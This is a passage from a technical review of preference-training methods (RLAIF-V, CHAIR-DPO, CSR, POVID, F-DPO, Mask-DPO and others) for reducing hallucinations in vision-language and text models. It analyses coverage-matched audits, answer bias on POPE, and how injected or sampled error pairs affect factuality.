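| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 76.2% | 77.3 | 2.8 | 84 |

All four trained models hallucinated less than the untrained model, but they also named fewer of the objects present, and none had a clearly higher F1. RLAIF-V came closest, with a gain of 1.8 points and a 95 percent interval from just below 0 to 4.0. On a second set of 500 images, RLAIF-V's gain was only 0.5 points, and CSR's F1 was 2.0 points lower than the untrained model's, with an interval that excluded zero.

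F1 treats a missing object and a false one as roughly equally bad, which may not suit every use. The audit therefore also compares hallucination rates at the same coverage. To make the untrained model stop earlier, Lee adds a constant $b$, the end-of-sequence bias, to the score of the end-of-sequence token at every step. The model always picks the token with the highest score, so it stops at the first step $t$ where

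$$\ell_t(\mathrm{EOS})+b\;\ge\;\max_{v\neq \mathrm{EOS}}\ell_t(v)$$

where $\ell_t(v)$ is the log-probability of token $v$ at that step and EOS is the end-of-sequence token. Suppose that after the second sentence the most likely next word has a probability of 60 percent and the end-of-sequence token 5 percent. Their log-probabilities differ by 2.49, so a bias of 2.5 ends the caption there. The bias changes nothing before that point. The shortened caption is simply the beginning of the ordinary one, and a single run of the model is enough to work out the captions for every positive bias.

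Lee raised the bias until the untrained model's coverage fell to the trained model's. Lee chose the bias on a random half of the images and compared the models on the other half, then swapped the halves, and repeated this for five random splits. This prevents the bias from fitting chance features of the images used for the comparison.

The stopping share is the fraction of the trained model's improvement that early stopping reproduces:

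$$s=1-\frac{H_{\text{stopped}}-H_{\text{trained}}}{H_{\text{untrained}}-H_{\text{trained}}}$$

where each $H$ is a hallucination rate. For RLAIF-V, CHAIRi is 14.4 percent for the untrained model, about 7.7 for the untrained model stopped early, and 3.4 for the trained model. The raw gain is 11.0 points, of which 4.3 remain at equal coverage, so the stopping share is 61 percent.

### What remains at equal coverage

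The table shows CHAIRi gains in percentage points on COCO images, with 95 percent intervals in brackets. The second set contains 500 different images.

| Model | Raw gain | Gain at equal coverage | Stopping share | Gain at equal coverage, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 11.0 | 4.3 (2.6 to 6.1) | 61% | 5.0 (3.5 to 6.4) |
| CHAIR-DPO | 10.5 | 2.4 (1.0 to 4.1) | 77% | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
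| CSR | 8.9 | 1.3 (0.0 to 2.8) | 86% | 2.5 (1.1 to 3.6) |
| HA-DPO | 2.3 | −1.5 (−4.4 to 1.3) | Too uncertain | 1.1 (−0.4 to 3.1) |

Most of the improvement from the three sampled methods disappears once coverage is equal. RLAIF-V and CHAIR-DPO still have an advantage on both sets, CSR has a small one, and the audit detected none for HA-DPO.

CHAIRi may exaggerate the trained models' remaining advantage because it counts repeated mentions. At equal coverage, their captions are 1.3 to 1.8 times as long as the stopped models' captions and mention objects more often. CHAIRs measures the share of captions that contain a hallucinated object, so repeated mentions don't affect it. RLAIF-V hallucinated in 14.8 percent of its captions, compared with 22.4 percent for the stopped model, and CHAIR-DPO in 14.0 percent, compared with 18.6 percent. CSR hallucinated in 21.0 percent, compared with 20.0 percent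 for the stopped model, so its small advantage on CHAIRi may come entirely from repetition.

On AMBER, RLAIF-V lost only 1.8 points of coverage and kept 3.6 points of its 4.5-point gain. CHAIR-DPO kept 1.6 of its 4.4 points, and CSR kept none of its gain. Naming fewer objects therefore explains much of RLAIF-V's gain on COCO images but little of its gain on AMBER. AMBER's object lists are broader than COCO's, so RLAIF-V's captions may still describe many things that the COCO test does not count.

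Another of Lee's tests suggests that RLAIF-V did learn to use the image better. The untrained model's captions contained 3,177 mentions of real objects and 534 of hallucinated ones. Lee fed these captions word by word to each trained model and measured how much training had changed the probability of each object's name.

| Model | Change for real objects | Change for hallucinated objects | Difference | Difference with the wrong image |
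|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | −2.70 | −6.92 | 4.21 | 0.85 |
| CHAIR-DPO | −0.03 | −0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| CSR | 0.05 | −0.27 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| HA-DPO | −0.03 | −0.11 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| POVID | 0.12 | −0.30 | 0.42 | 1.04 |

The changes are in nats. RLAIF-V made hallucinated objects far less likely than real ones, and most of that difference vanished when the model received an unrelated image. For the other models, the difference was small and no larger with the correct image than with an unrelated one, so they may have learned which objects are risky to mention in a given text. The test can miss some learning because it makes each model follow the untrained model's wording, when a model writing freely may avoid a false object by starting a different sentence.

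RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR all use sampled pairs, so sampling alone can't explain RLAIF-V's result. Its claim-by-claim verifier and four rounds of training are other possible reasons.

Asking the untrained model to describe the image "briefly" lowered its CHAIRi from 14.4 to 11.5 percent, while coverage fell only from 80.5 to 79.0 percent. Early stopping gave a CHAIRi of 13.2 percent at that coverage, although the difference could be chance. A better way of shortening captions than early stopping might therefore reproduce even more of the gains. The audit covers only one base model, one detailed-description prompt and one decoding method, and it doesn't measure errors in attributes or relations.

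### Longer captions do not bring the objects back

Matching captions by length instead of coverage would have hidden most of this effect. When Lee stopped the untrained model at each trained model's average word count, the stopping share was only 0 to 24 percent. RLAIF-V writes slightly longer captions than the untrained model but names about one fewer type of object in each, so matching its length did not require shortening the untrained model's captions. The untrained model reaches RLAIF-V's coverage in 52 words, compared with 93 for RLAIF-V.

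Stopping too soon is therefore not why the trained models name fewer objects. To check this, Lee made them write longer captions by applying a negative bias to the end-of-sequence token. The next table shows the highest coverage each model achieved while fewer than 5 percent of its captions reached the length limit.

| Model | Words per caption | Lost coverage recovered | Added object mentions that named a new type |
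|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 93 to 98 | 2% | 6 of 93 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 78 to 117 | 9% | 38 of 989 |
| CSR | 75 to 90 | 4% | 19 of 529 |

The extra text mostly mentioned objects that the caption had already named. In one example, the caption already mentioned the people and the cake, and RLAIF-V added a sentence about a bride and groom enjoying their cake. HA-DPO recovered more than half of its lost coverage, but it had lost only 4.5 points.

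The untrained model's captions contained about half of the real objects that RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR had missed, but also many false ones. On the second set of images, only 39 to 42 percent of the object types that the untrained model named and a trained model left out were present, compared with 73 percent of all the types the untrained model named. The trained models had mostly dropped doubtful objects, as in the example of the book and the television. That may be a good tradeoff for an application where a false object is much worse than a missing one.

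Lee then tried to restore the missing objects with a program that added sentences such as "There is also a handbag in the image" for objects the untrained model had named with enough confidence. Coverage returned to within one point of the untrained model's. The share of distinct named objects that were not in the image rose from 8.4 to 21.6 percent for RLAIF-V. It ended at 25.0 percent for CHAIR-DPO and 25.8 percent for CSR, compared with 26.9 percent for the untrained model. Only RLAIF-V still had a clear advantage, of 3.1 points, over the untrained model stopped at the same coverage.

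### Why injected pairs may preserve coverage

These methods score sampled captions in a way that encourages the model to leave objects out. RLAIF-V counts only false claims, so if the model is unsure whether there is a book in the photograph, mentioning it can only make the score worse. Yu and colleagues balance the lengths of the two captions, but RLAIF-V's captions are long and still name few objects, so balancing length doesn't protect coverage.

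CHAIR-DPO ranks captions by CHAIRi, which gives some credit for true objects because they enlarge the denominator. But naming another object lowers the expected score only if its chance of being false is smaller than the caption's current hallucination rate. If one in ten mentions is already false, the new object must be more than 90 percent likely to be in the image. LLaVA-1.5-7B omits more objects when $\beta$, the penalty for departing from the reference model, is weaker. When Compagnoni and colleagues reduced $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.2, the share of AMBER captions with a hallucination fell from 18.4 to 14.7 percent, and coverage fell from 48.7 to 46.6 percent.

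*Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models* (CSR, 2024) does not explicitly reward coverage either. CLIP's rating makes up 90 percent of the score, and the probability of the text makes up the rest.

In many injected pairs, by contrast, the chosen caption names a true object where the rejected one names a false object, so training favours correct statements rather than omissions. The chosen captions may also help to raise coverage, as they probably did in the Apple study, where coverage rose.

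POVID is the only injection method in Lee's audit. It did preserve coverage, but it hardly reduced hallucination:

| Measure | No preference training | POVID |
|---|---|---|
| CHAIRi on COCO | 14.4% | 13.7% |
| CHAIRs on COCO | 47.2% | 58.0% |
| Coverage on COCO | 80.5% | 81.4% |
| Words per caption on COCO | 90 | 97 |
| AMBER CHAIR | 7.5% | 9.8% |
| AMBER coverage | 51.8% | 52.4% |

POVID improved CHAIRi by 0.72 points, with an interval from −0.70 to 2.04. Its coverage was no lower than the untrained model's, so ending captions early could not explain any of the improvement. However, 54 more of the 500 captions contained a hallucination, and the hallucination rate on AMBER also rose. CHAIRi could still fall slightly because the POVID model wrote longer captions, which can lower the share of mentioned objects that are false.

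The AMBER result is worse than the 7.4 percent that Yang and colleagues measured for POVID's released weights. The two tests agree closely on the untrained model, so the gap may come from testing different POVID releases. Neither test supports the large reduction reported in the POVID paper.

We can't tell from a single weak model whether injected pairs generally keep coverage high but lead to more hallucination. The HALVA paper reports a modest reduction in hallucination and slightly higher coverage, a better result than POVID's. APASI might behave differently, because its rejected captions often contain an object that the chosen captions don't mention, which could teach the model to leave objects out. Nobody has yet compared either method with an untrained model at equal coverage.

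The way a pair is made can also change caption length. In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) first created pairs by giving the model a hint, true or false, about the objects in an image for only one of its two responses. They found that this could train the model to write very short or very long descriptions. Two of their remedies were to give hints for both responses and to inject a false sentence into a finished description, which leaves the description's structure mostly unchanged.

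Sampled methods could also reward coverage directly. *Painting with Words* (2025) uses separate reward models for hallucination and richness of detail. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) found that using a single overall score per caption led to much shorter captions during reinforcement learning. Its method kept captions longer by comparing them claim by claim, which allows it to penalise missing facts.

### Answering "no" more often on POPE

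RLAIF-V's losses on POPE have a similar explanation. A model with perfect vision would answer "yes" to half of POPE's questions. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" to only 41 to 44 percent before preference training, and to about 34 percent after RLAIF-V training.

To test whether this shift accounts for the lost accuracy, Lee added a constant to the untrained model's log-odds of answering "yes" instead of "no". The constant made the untrained model answer "yes" as often as each trained model. The table gives the results for the adversarial version of POPE.

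| Model | "Yes" answers | Accuracy | Accuracy compared with the shifted untrained model | Same answer as the shifted untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 43.9% | 85.1% | | |
| RLAIF-V | 34.6% | 81.7% | −0.2 points | 96.5% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 42.3% | 84.8% | +0.1 points | 98.2% |
| CSR | 43.7% | 85.1% | 0.0 points | 99.2% |
| HA-DPO | 41.2% | 83.7% | −0.8 points | 94.1% |
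| POVID | 48.3% | | −0.4 points | |

RLAIF-V lost 3.4 points of accuracy here and 5.6 on the random version. A single constant shift reproduced almost all of both losses. RLAIF-V needs stronger evidence before it answers "yes", but it has probably not become worse at telling present objects from absent ones. It hasn't become better at this either, though its captions suggest it uses the image more. POVID shifted towards "yes" instead, and was no more accurate than the untrained model with the same shift.

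CSR's caption coverage fell by more than 14 points, but its POPE answers hardly changed, so it can apparently still recognise many objects that it no longer mentions. Leaving objects out of captions and saying "no" to questions are therefore separate effects, and a stable POPE score doesn't show that a model's captions are as complete as before.

The shift towards "no" isn't limited to sampled pairs. Khayatan and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on pairs that mostly used hints to produce the error, while roughly a quarter contained injected errors. On their own test, the model's accuracy on absent but plausible objects rose from 58.5 to 76.5 percent, while its accuracy on present objects fell from 94.9 to 87.4 percent. When they trained Qwen2-VL-7B the same way, its accuracy on present objects stayed at about 93 percent. A fifth of the training examples were yes/no questions like those in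 POPE, which may have contributed to the shift in LLaVA.

The share of "yes" answers also depends on how the test program reads them. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (Jayakumar and Thilak, 2026) found that LLaVA-1.5-7B always began its answer with "Yes" or "No" as a capitalised token with a leading space. When the program instead compared the scores of the lowercase tokens without a space, the share of "yes" answers on the adversarial version of POPE rose from 45 to 76 percent and F1 fell from 82.2 to 76.1, although the model's answers did not change. A difference in the share of "yes" answers between two papers is therefore hard to interpret unless both read the answers the same way.

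## What text-only factuality experiments show about transfer

Text-only language models also make false statements, and researchers train them on preference pairs in much the same ways. The main difference is that the verifier needs a source document or general knowledge instead of an image. Summarization is closer to captioning than writing a biography from memory is, because the model receives the source and can avoid errors by relying on it more. A model writing a biography from memory has no source in its prompt and may never have learned the facts.

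The experiments described here train language models on text. They can show that a method works in a new setting, but not that training a vision-language model on captions makes it more truthful about text. No text-only DPO experiment seems to compare injected and sampled factual errors using the same model and the same chosen answers, so the evidence comes from partial comparisons.

### Summaries of a given document

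Injected errors in summaries can differ greatly from real ones. In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) trained detectors to decide whether a summary was faithful to a news article. One training set contained injected errors, such as swapped names, numbers and pronouns. Another used the tenth-best output of a paraphrasing model, which is more likely than the best one to contain errors. They tested the detectors on real summaries from CNN/Daily Mail, where summaries stay close to the article's wording, and XSum, where a single sentence rephrases a whole BBC article. The table shows accuracy in percent, where guessing would give 50.

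| Training data | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Injected errors | 72–77 | 51–54 |
| Low-ranked paraphrases | 64–72 | 52–54 |
| Human labels on 2,000 XSum summaries | 56 (best detector) | 66–79 |

The detectors trained on artificial errors were right more than 90 percent of the time on new errors of the same kind, but did only slightly better than chance on real XSum summaries. About 60 percent of the real errors in XSum introduced information that was not in the article, while most errors in CNN/Daily Mail mixed up information from the article. Swapping two names from the article imitates only the second kind of error. Detectors trained on real errors, using XSum labels, also transferred poorly to CNN/Daily Mail.

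This shows that a model can become very good at recognising injected errors and still miss real ones. But the model here is a detector, which only classifies text, so the result doesn't show what DPO would learn.

*CLIFF* (Cao and Wang, 2021) comes closest to a direct comparison. Cao and Wang trained two summarization models, BART and PEGASUS, on correct summaries and on false ones from several sources. They used a contrastive loss, which makes the model's internal representations of correct summaries more alike and separates them from those of false summaries. The table shows how much training on each kind of error changed the score on QuestEval, an automatic measure of factual consistency, compared with training on correct summaries alone.

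| Source of the false summary | Example | BART, XSum | BART, CNN/Daily Mail | PEGASUS, XSum | PEGASUS, CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other articles | An unrelated summary | +0.09 | +0.05 | +0.14 | +0.82 |
| Name swapped with another from the article | Bettisfield | +0.21 | +0.11 | +0.59 | +0.95 |
| Name refilled without the article | A field in South Yorkshire | +0.23 | +0.04 | +0.59 | +0.92 |
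| Rest of the summary rewritten with the article | Nottinghamshire, with a new ending | +0.06 | +0.10 | +0.59 | +0.78 |
| Model's own low-confidence summary | A golden owl from a Lancashire coal mine | +0.26 | +0.11 | +0.71 | +0.64 |

For the last row, the program treated one of the model's own summaries as false if the model gave a low probability to the first token of a name or number. This verifier needs little compute and relies on the observation that invented names tend to have low probabilities.

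Training on the model's own errors helped most on XSum, but with PEGASUS on CNN/Daily Mail it helped least. Most of the gaps in QuestEval scores are tiny, and QuestEval correlates only moderately with the share of wrong words that human annotators found. There is better evidence that unrelated summaries helped less on XSum. Human judges compared summaries of 100 XSum articles with those from ordinary training. They found the new summary more factual in 31 percent of cases and less factual in 7 percent when the model had trained on its own errors, compared with 22 and 10 percent when it had trained on unrelated summaries. On CNN/Daily Mail, the two kinds of training did equally well.

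The ranking also depends on the loss. Cao and Wang repeated the test with unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of every word in a false summary, including the correct words. With BART on XSum, training against the model's own errors lowered QuestEval by 1.08 points, while training against refilled names raised it by 0.12. DPO also lowers the probability of a whole rejected response, but only relative to the chosen one, so neither result reliably predicts how DPO would behave.

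*Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback* (2024) builds preference pairs from the model's own summaries. The chosen summary comes from beam search, which looks for highly probable text, and the rejected one comes from random sampling, which tends to produce less faithful text. The paper reports better automatic scores than with human preference data. But no verifier checks the individual pairs, so a faithful summary can become the rejected response.

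Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *TrueBrief*, apply DPO to injected errors. They replace names and other entities in a correct summary with false ones, then reword some sentences and add unsupported information. They tested different amounts of injection on a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters:

| Errors in the rejected summaries | Share of faithful statements |
|---|---|
| None | 0.73 |
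| False entities only | 0.71 |
| False entities and one reworded sentence | 0.77 |
| False entities and at least half of the sentences reworded | 0.71 |
| All three kinds | 0.74 |

The pattern resembles APASI's results with images, where single-word swaps barely helped and replacing too many sentences weakened the effect. Lakara and colleagues suggest that uncontrolled injection teaches the model the style of the chosen summaries instead of faithfulness. The differences are small, though, and GPT-4o assigned the scores.

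The benefit also shrank in larger models. DPO raised the share of faithful statements from 0.72 to 0.77 at 0.5 billion parameters and from 0.81 to 0.86 at 1.5 billion, and both times it beat ordinary fine-tuning on the correct summaries. DPO and fine-tuning scored the same in the larger models, 0.93 at 3 billion parameters and 0.96 at 7 billion. Larger models may no longer make the kinds of errors the editor injects, or they may make too few errors for a difference to show. A comparison with sampled pairs would help distinguish these explanations, but the study did not include one.

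### Answers from memory

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) used sampled pairs in an early text-only factuality experiment, *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. They collected ten model-written biographies of each of 296 people. A program split each biography into claims and calculated its FActScore, the share of claims that the person's Wikipedia article supports. In every pair with different scores, the higher-scoring biography became the chosen response. Ten biographies make 45 pairs per person, so the whole set has at most 13,320.

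Another version scores claims without a Wikipedia article. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, a language model answers it 20 times, and the claim's score is the share of answers in the largest matching group. If 15 of 20 answers name the same birthplace, the score is 0.75. This measures consistency, so a false claim would score high if the model kept giving the same wrong answer.

| Model and training | Correct claims per biography | False claims per biography | Share correct |
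|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1-7B, fine-tuning only | 13.8 | 12.2 | 57% |
| Llama-1-7B, DPO with Wikipedia check | 14.8 | 3.8 | 81% |
| Llama-1-7B, DPO with consistency check | 10.6 | 2.9 | 78% |
| Llama-2-7B, fine-tuning only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70% |
| Llama-2-7B, DPO with Wikipedia check | 17.1 | 2.0 | 90% |
| Llama-2-7B, DPO with consistency check | 11.3 | 2.1 | 85% |

With the Wikipedia check, both models made more correct claims and fewer false ones, so leaving things out can't explain the improvement. By contrast, most of the vision-language models in Lee's audit lost coverage. Human fact-checkers also found that Llama-1's accuracy rose from 58 percent before DPO to 85 percent after it. The Llama-2 result may not be purely on-policy, because Tian and colleagues say in their dataset description that the answers came from Llama-1-7B.

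A long answer usually mixes true and false sentences, so ordinary DPO rewards some errors and penalises some truths. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, have a separate model label each sentence, and leave the misleading ones out of the loss:

$$s_{\mathrm{mask}}(y_w)=\sum_{i\in T_w}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,i}\mid x,y_{w,<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{w,i}\mid x,y_{w,<i})},\qquad s_{\mathrm{mask}}(y_l)=\sum_{j\in F_l}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,j}\mid x,y_{l,<j})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,j}\mid x,y_{l,<j})}$$

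where

- $y_{w,i}$ is sentence $i$ of the chosen answer, and $y_{w,<i}$ the sentences before it;
- $T_w$ is the set of true sentences in the chosen answer;
- $F_l$ is the set of false sentences in the rejected answer.

Suppose the chosen answer has four true sentences and one false one, and the rejected answer has two true and three false. Ordinary DPO trains on all ten sentences, while the masked loss uses only the four true ones from the chosen answer and the three false ones from the rejected answer.

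Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 8,000 questions and tested it on 177 others about different topics.

| Source of the answers | Loss | Correct sentences | False sentences | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | | 461 | 476 | 49.2% |
| Llama | DPO | 447 | 206 | 68.4% |
| Llama | Masked DPO | 548 | 161 | 77.5% |
| InternLM2-7B | Masked DPO | 419 | 297 | 59.4% |
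| Llama, with a reference document for the chosen answer | Masked DPO | 877 | 1,347 | 39.4% |

The 18-point gap between Llama's and InternLM's answers is the clearest text-only evidence that a model learns more about factuality from its own responses. It fits the argument for on-policy data better than the general chat experiments by Sun, Li and colleagues, in which some models gained more from outside text. But Gu and colleagues changed both responses in each pair, and InternLM's chosen answers may have contained facts that Llama didn't know. The gap therefore doesn't show that Llama's own errors make better rejected responses.

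The scores may also overstate the overall gain, because the same model labelled the training sentences and graded the test. FActScore rose only from 19.4 to 25.6 percent on the same questions.

On biographies, which were not part of the training, the model averaged 16.8 correct and 31.6 false claims per biography before training, and 12.2 and 15.2 afterwards. Randomly deleting claims from the original biographies until 12.2 correct ones remained would have left about 22.8 false ones. Making fewer claims could therefore account for a little over half of the fall in false claims. This is a much cruder test than Lee's, and deleting the least certain claims first would probably account for more.

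Recent training for answering from memory also uses injected errors. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) describe one such method, F-DPO, in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*. They took preference pairs from an existing dataset and had GPT-4o-mini label each response as factual or hallucinated. They then used a language model to add plausible false claims to some of the correct responses. If a pair's chosen response was hallucinated and its rejected response was factual, they swapped the two. The final set had 45,000 pairs. The table shows the percentage of test answers with noticeable factual errors.

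| Model | No further training | DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2 | 40.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 8.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 15.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 8.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8 | 14.2 | 11.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 0.8 |

F-DPO reduced errors in six of the seven models. But it also subtracts a constant of 100 from the gap $s(y_w)-s(y_l)$ whenever only the rejected response is false. If $\beta$ is 0.1, such a pair starts with a DPO weight of almost 1 instead of 0.5. When the gap reaches 30 nats, its weight is still 0.999, compared with 0.047 under ordinary DPO. The model therefore keeps learning from pairs that would have little effect under ordinary DPO.

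The improvement could come from this constant, the swapped labels or the injected errors. Chaduvula and colleagues did not include sampled pairs for comparison. GPT-4o-mini labelled the data and also graded the answers. On TruthfulQA, a separate test of common misconceptions, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on questions with one correct option rose from 50.0 to 58.5 percent.

Other injected datasets are less specific to facts. For *A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data* (2025), GPT-4o wrote slightly worse versions of 130,852 answers to clinical tasks, each with one of 12 kinds of fault. The faults include factual inaccuracy but also brevity and spelling errors, so a model trained on these pairs could improve without becoming more factual.

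### Chosen answers with facts the model doesn't know

Training on a correct chosen answer can make a model less truthful. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-2-7B on biographies of 500 people. The model wrote some of the biographies unaided and others with retrieved documents, which made those more accurate.

| Training | Chosen biographies | Rejected biographies | Correct claims | False claims | FActScore |
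|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 14.4 | 22.0 | 39.1 |
| Fine-tuning | From memory | | 13.4 | 21.8 | 37.9 |
| Fine-tuning | With documents | | 13.5 | 23.7 | 35.7 |
| DPO | From memory, high-scoring | From memory, low-scoring | 15.4 | 20.7 | 41.6 |
| DPO | With documents | From memory | 12.7 | 34.9 | 23.5 |

The biographies written with documents had a FActScore of 55.4, yet using them as chosen responses led to the worst result. Lin and colleagues attribute this to facts in the biographies that the model hadn't already learned. Suppose the chosen biography gives an obscure painter's year of birth as 1843. Training can teach the model that date, but it also makes the model more likely to state a precise year for other painters, and it will make up the years it hasn't learned. Captions differ because the image usually contains the missing information, although the encoder may miss small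 details.

Gu and colleagues got a similar result when Llama wrote the chosen answers with a reference document. After training, the model's answers averaged almost 13 sentences, up from about five, with nearly twice as many correct sentences and nearly three times as many false ones. Gu and colleagues suspect that using different prompts for the chosen and rejected answers caused the problem.

Length partly explains the results of both experiments. Text written with access to a document contains more detail, and DPO may learn to prefer detail. In Lin and colleagues' test, the number of claims per biography rose from 36 to 48. But the number of correct claims fell, so the model did more than add guesses to an otherwise unchanged biography.

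*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) tests unknown facts more directly, although it uses supervised fine-tuning instead of DPO. It starts with 3,468 human-written answers and removes claims that the base model can't recall. A stronger model writes five questions about each claim, and the base model answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two questions produce an answer that agrees with it and no more than two produce an answer that contradicts it. For Qwen3-4B, 79 percent of the factual claims passed. The stronger model then rewrites the answer without the claims that failed, or turns it into a refusal if too little remains.

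The table compares Recall Rewrite with other ways of preparing the answers, using results for 500 biographies. The figures for unsupported claims are calculated from the published shares.

| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims (approx.) | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0% |
| Model's own, unchecked | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 | 34.0% |
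| Model's own, after checking against Wikipedia | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 42.3% |
| Original, without claims the model finds unlikely | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 45.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2% |

The model trained with Recall Rewrite has the highest share of supported claims, but it refused to write half of the biographies. It made about ten supported claims in each biography it did write, the same as the model trained on the original answers. The paper's FActScore of 76.4 counts every refusal as fully supported. Without the refusals, the average would be about 52.

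Removing only the claims to which the model assigned low probability reduced unsupported claims by almost a third and lost hardly any supported ones. Avoiding unknown facts therefore doesn't always mean saying less. Becker and colleagues also report that they reproduced the effect by changing only the proportion of known claims in otherwise identical training data.

Using the model's own answers without checking them did not help. These answers can still contain guesses and false claims, so sampling improves factuality only if a verifier removes or rejects the errors.

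Summarization has a related problem when the reference summary contains facts missing from the article. Goyal and Durrett used their best detector to find unsupported words in XSum's reference summaries, then ignored those words during training. The average share of annotators who judged a summary factual rose from 37.4 to 46.5 percent.

Injected pairs for text could use the model's own correct answer as the chosen response, which would avoid most facts the model doesn't know. APASI already injects errors into the model's own captions. None of the experiments above tests this design on answers from memory, and it would still require checking that the original answer is true.

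### Traces of style and editing

In the Apple study, reward models seemed to recognise edited text instead of errors about the image. A related problem appears in text-only work. *RewardBench 2* (2025) collected ordinary wrong answers and wrong answers from models told to make subtle factual errors. The ordinary ones were harder for reward models to reject. This suggests that deliberate errors are easier to recognise, but it doesn't show that editing leaves traces, because the deliberately wrong answers were not edited versions of correct ones.

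A model can also learn style from pairs in which the rejected answer contains no error. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) trained a model on documents containing new facts, then built pairs with reference answers as chosen and the model's own answers as rejected. About two-thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct and differed from the reference mainly in length and wording. Ordinary DPO on these pairs did not improve accuracy.

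Their solution is to reverse the pairs in which both answers are correct. With $\Delta=s(y_w)-s(y_l)$, the basic loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}=\begin{cases}-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) & \text{if the rejected answer is false}\\[2pt] -w\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta) & \text{if it is correct}\end{cases}\qquad w=\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the share of pairs with a false rejected answer. If 100 of 300 pairs have a false one, $p$ is 1/3 and $w$ is 1/2. The 100 ordinary pairs push the model towards the reference style with a total weight of 100, and the 200 reversed pairs push it away with the same total weight. Style cancels out, while the factual difference in the 100 ordinary pairs remains. The cancellation is exact only at the start of training, and it assumes that the difference in style is the same in every pair.

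This version did improve accuracy on questions about the documents. It would not directly fix injected pairs, because nearly all of their rejected answers are false, which leaves almost no pairs to reverse. An editor could also rewrite some answers harmlessly and use those as the reversed pairs. This extrapolates from the method, and Yamamoto and Kawahara did not test it.

### Which findings carry over

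| Finding from images | Tested or inferred in text | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Implausible errors teach little | Tested on summaries, inferred for answers from memory | Probably, though unrelated summaries worked well on CNN/Daily Mail |
| Edited text leaves traces | Deliberate errors tested with reward models, inferred for edited text and DPO | Probably |
| Fewer claims can pass for accuracy | Tested on answers from memory | Yes, but some training also adds correct claims |
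| A model learns more from its own responses | Tested against another model's answers, inferred for injected errors | Probably, if a verifier checks them |
| Hiding the input produces useful errors | Tested on summaries without DPO | Possibly for summaries, not for answers from memory |
| A cheap object detector can verify responses | Inferred | Only for simple facts about names and numbers |

Unknown facts are missing from this table because they are a much smaller problem for captions.

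BDHS and POVID hide or blur the image, and the equivalent for summaries is to hide the article. Cao and Wang did this by having BART refill a missing name without the article, and the results were about as good as when the summarization model rewrote the text with the article available. Their loss was not DPO, so this is limited support for using the method with DPO. When a model answers from memory, there is no input to hide except the question. Researchers can instruct the model to make mistakes, as for RewardBench 2, but those errors may be easier to recognise than the ones it ordinarily makes.

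The equivalent of the object detectors in SENTINEL and CHAIR-DPO would be a program that checks whether each name in a summary appears in the article. It would miss the many real errors that put the right names in the wrong relation, such as reversing who sued whom.

Tian and colleagues tested a related shortcut for answers from memory, measuring the model's consistency only on names instead of on complete claims. After training with this shortcut, 69 percent of the claims in the model's biographies were correct, compared with 81 or 84 percent when complete claims were used. For medical answers, the difference was at most five percentage points.

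A full check against a source takes more work. According to Tian and colleagues, professional fact-checkers needed about nine minutes per biography, and automatic checks work only where a reliable reference exists. The choice of automatic check also affects the results. Gu and colleagues got 68.4 percent correct sentences from ordinary DPO with their own sentence labels, but 56.8 percent from Tian and colleagues' method, which used FActScore to rank the answers. When FActScore graded the test, ordinary DPO still scored higher, but by less than one point.
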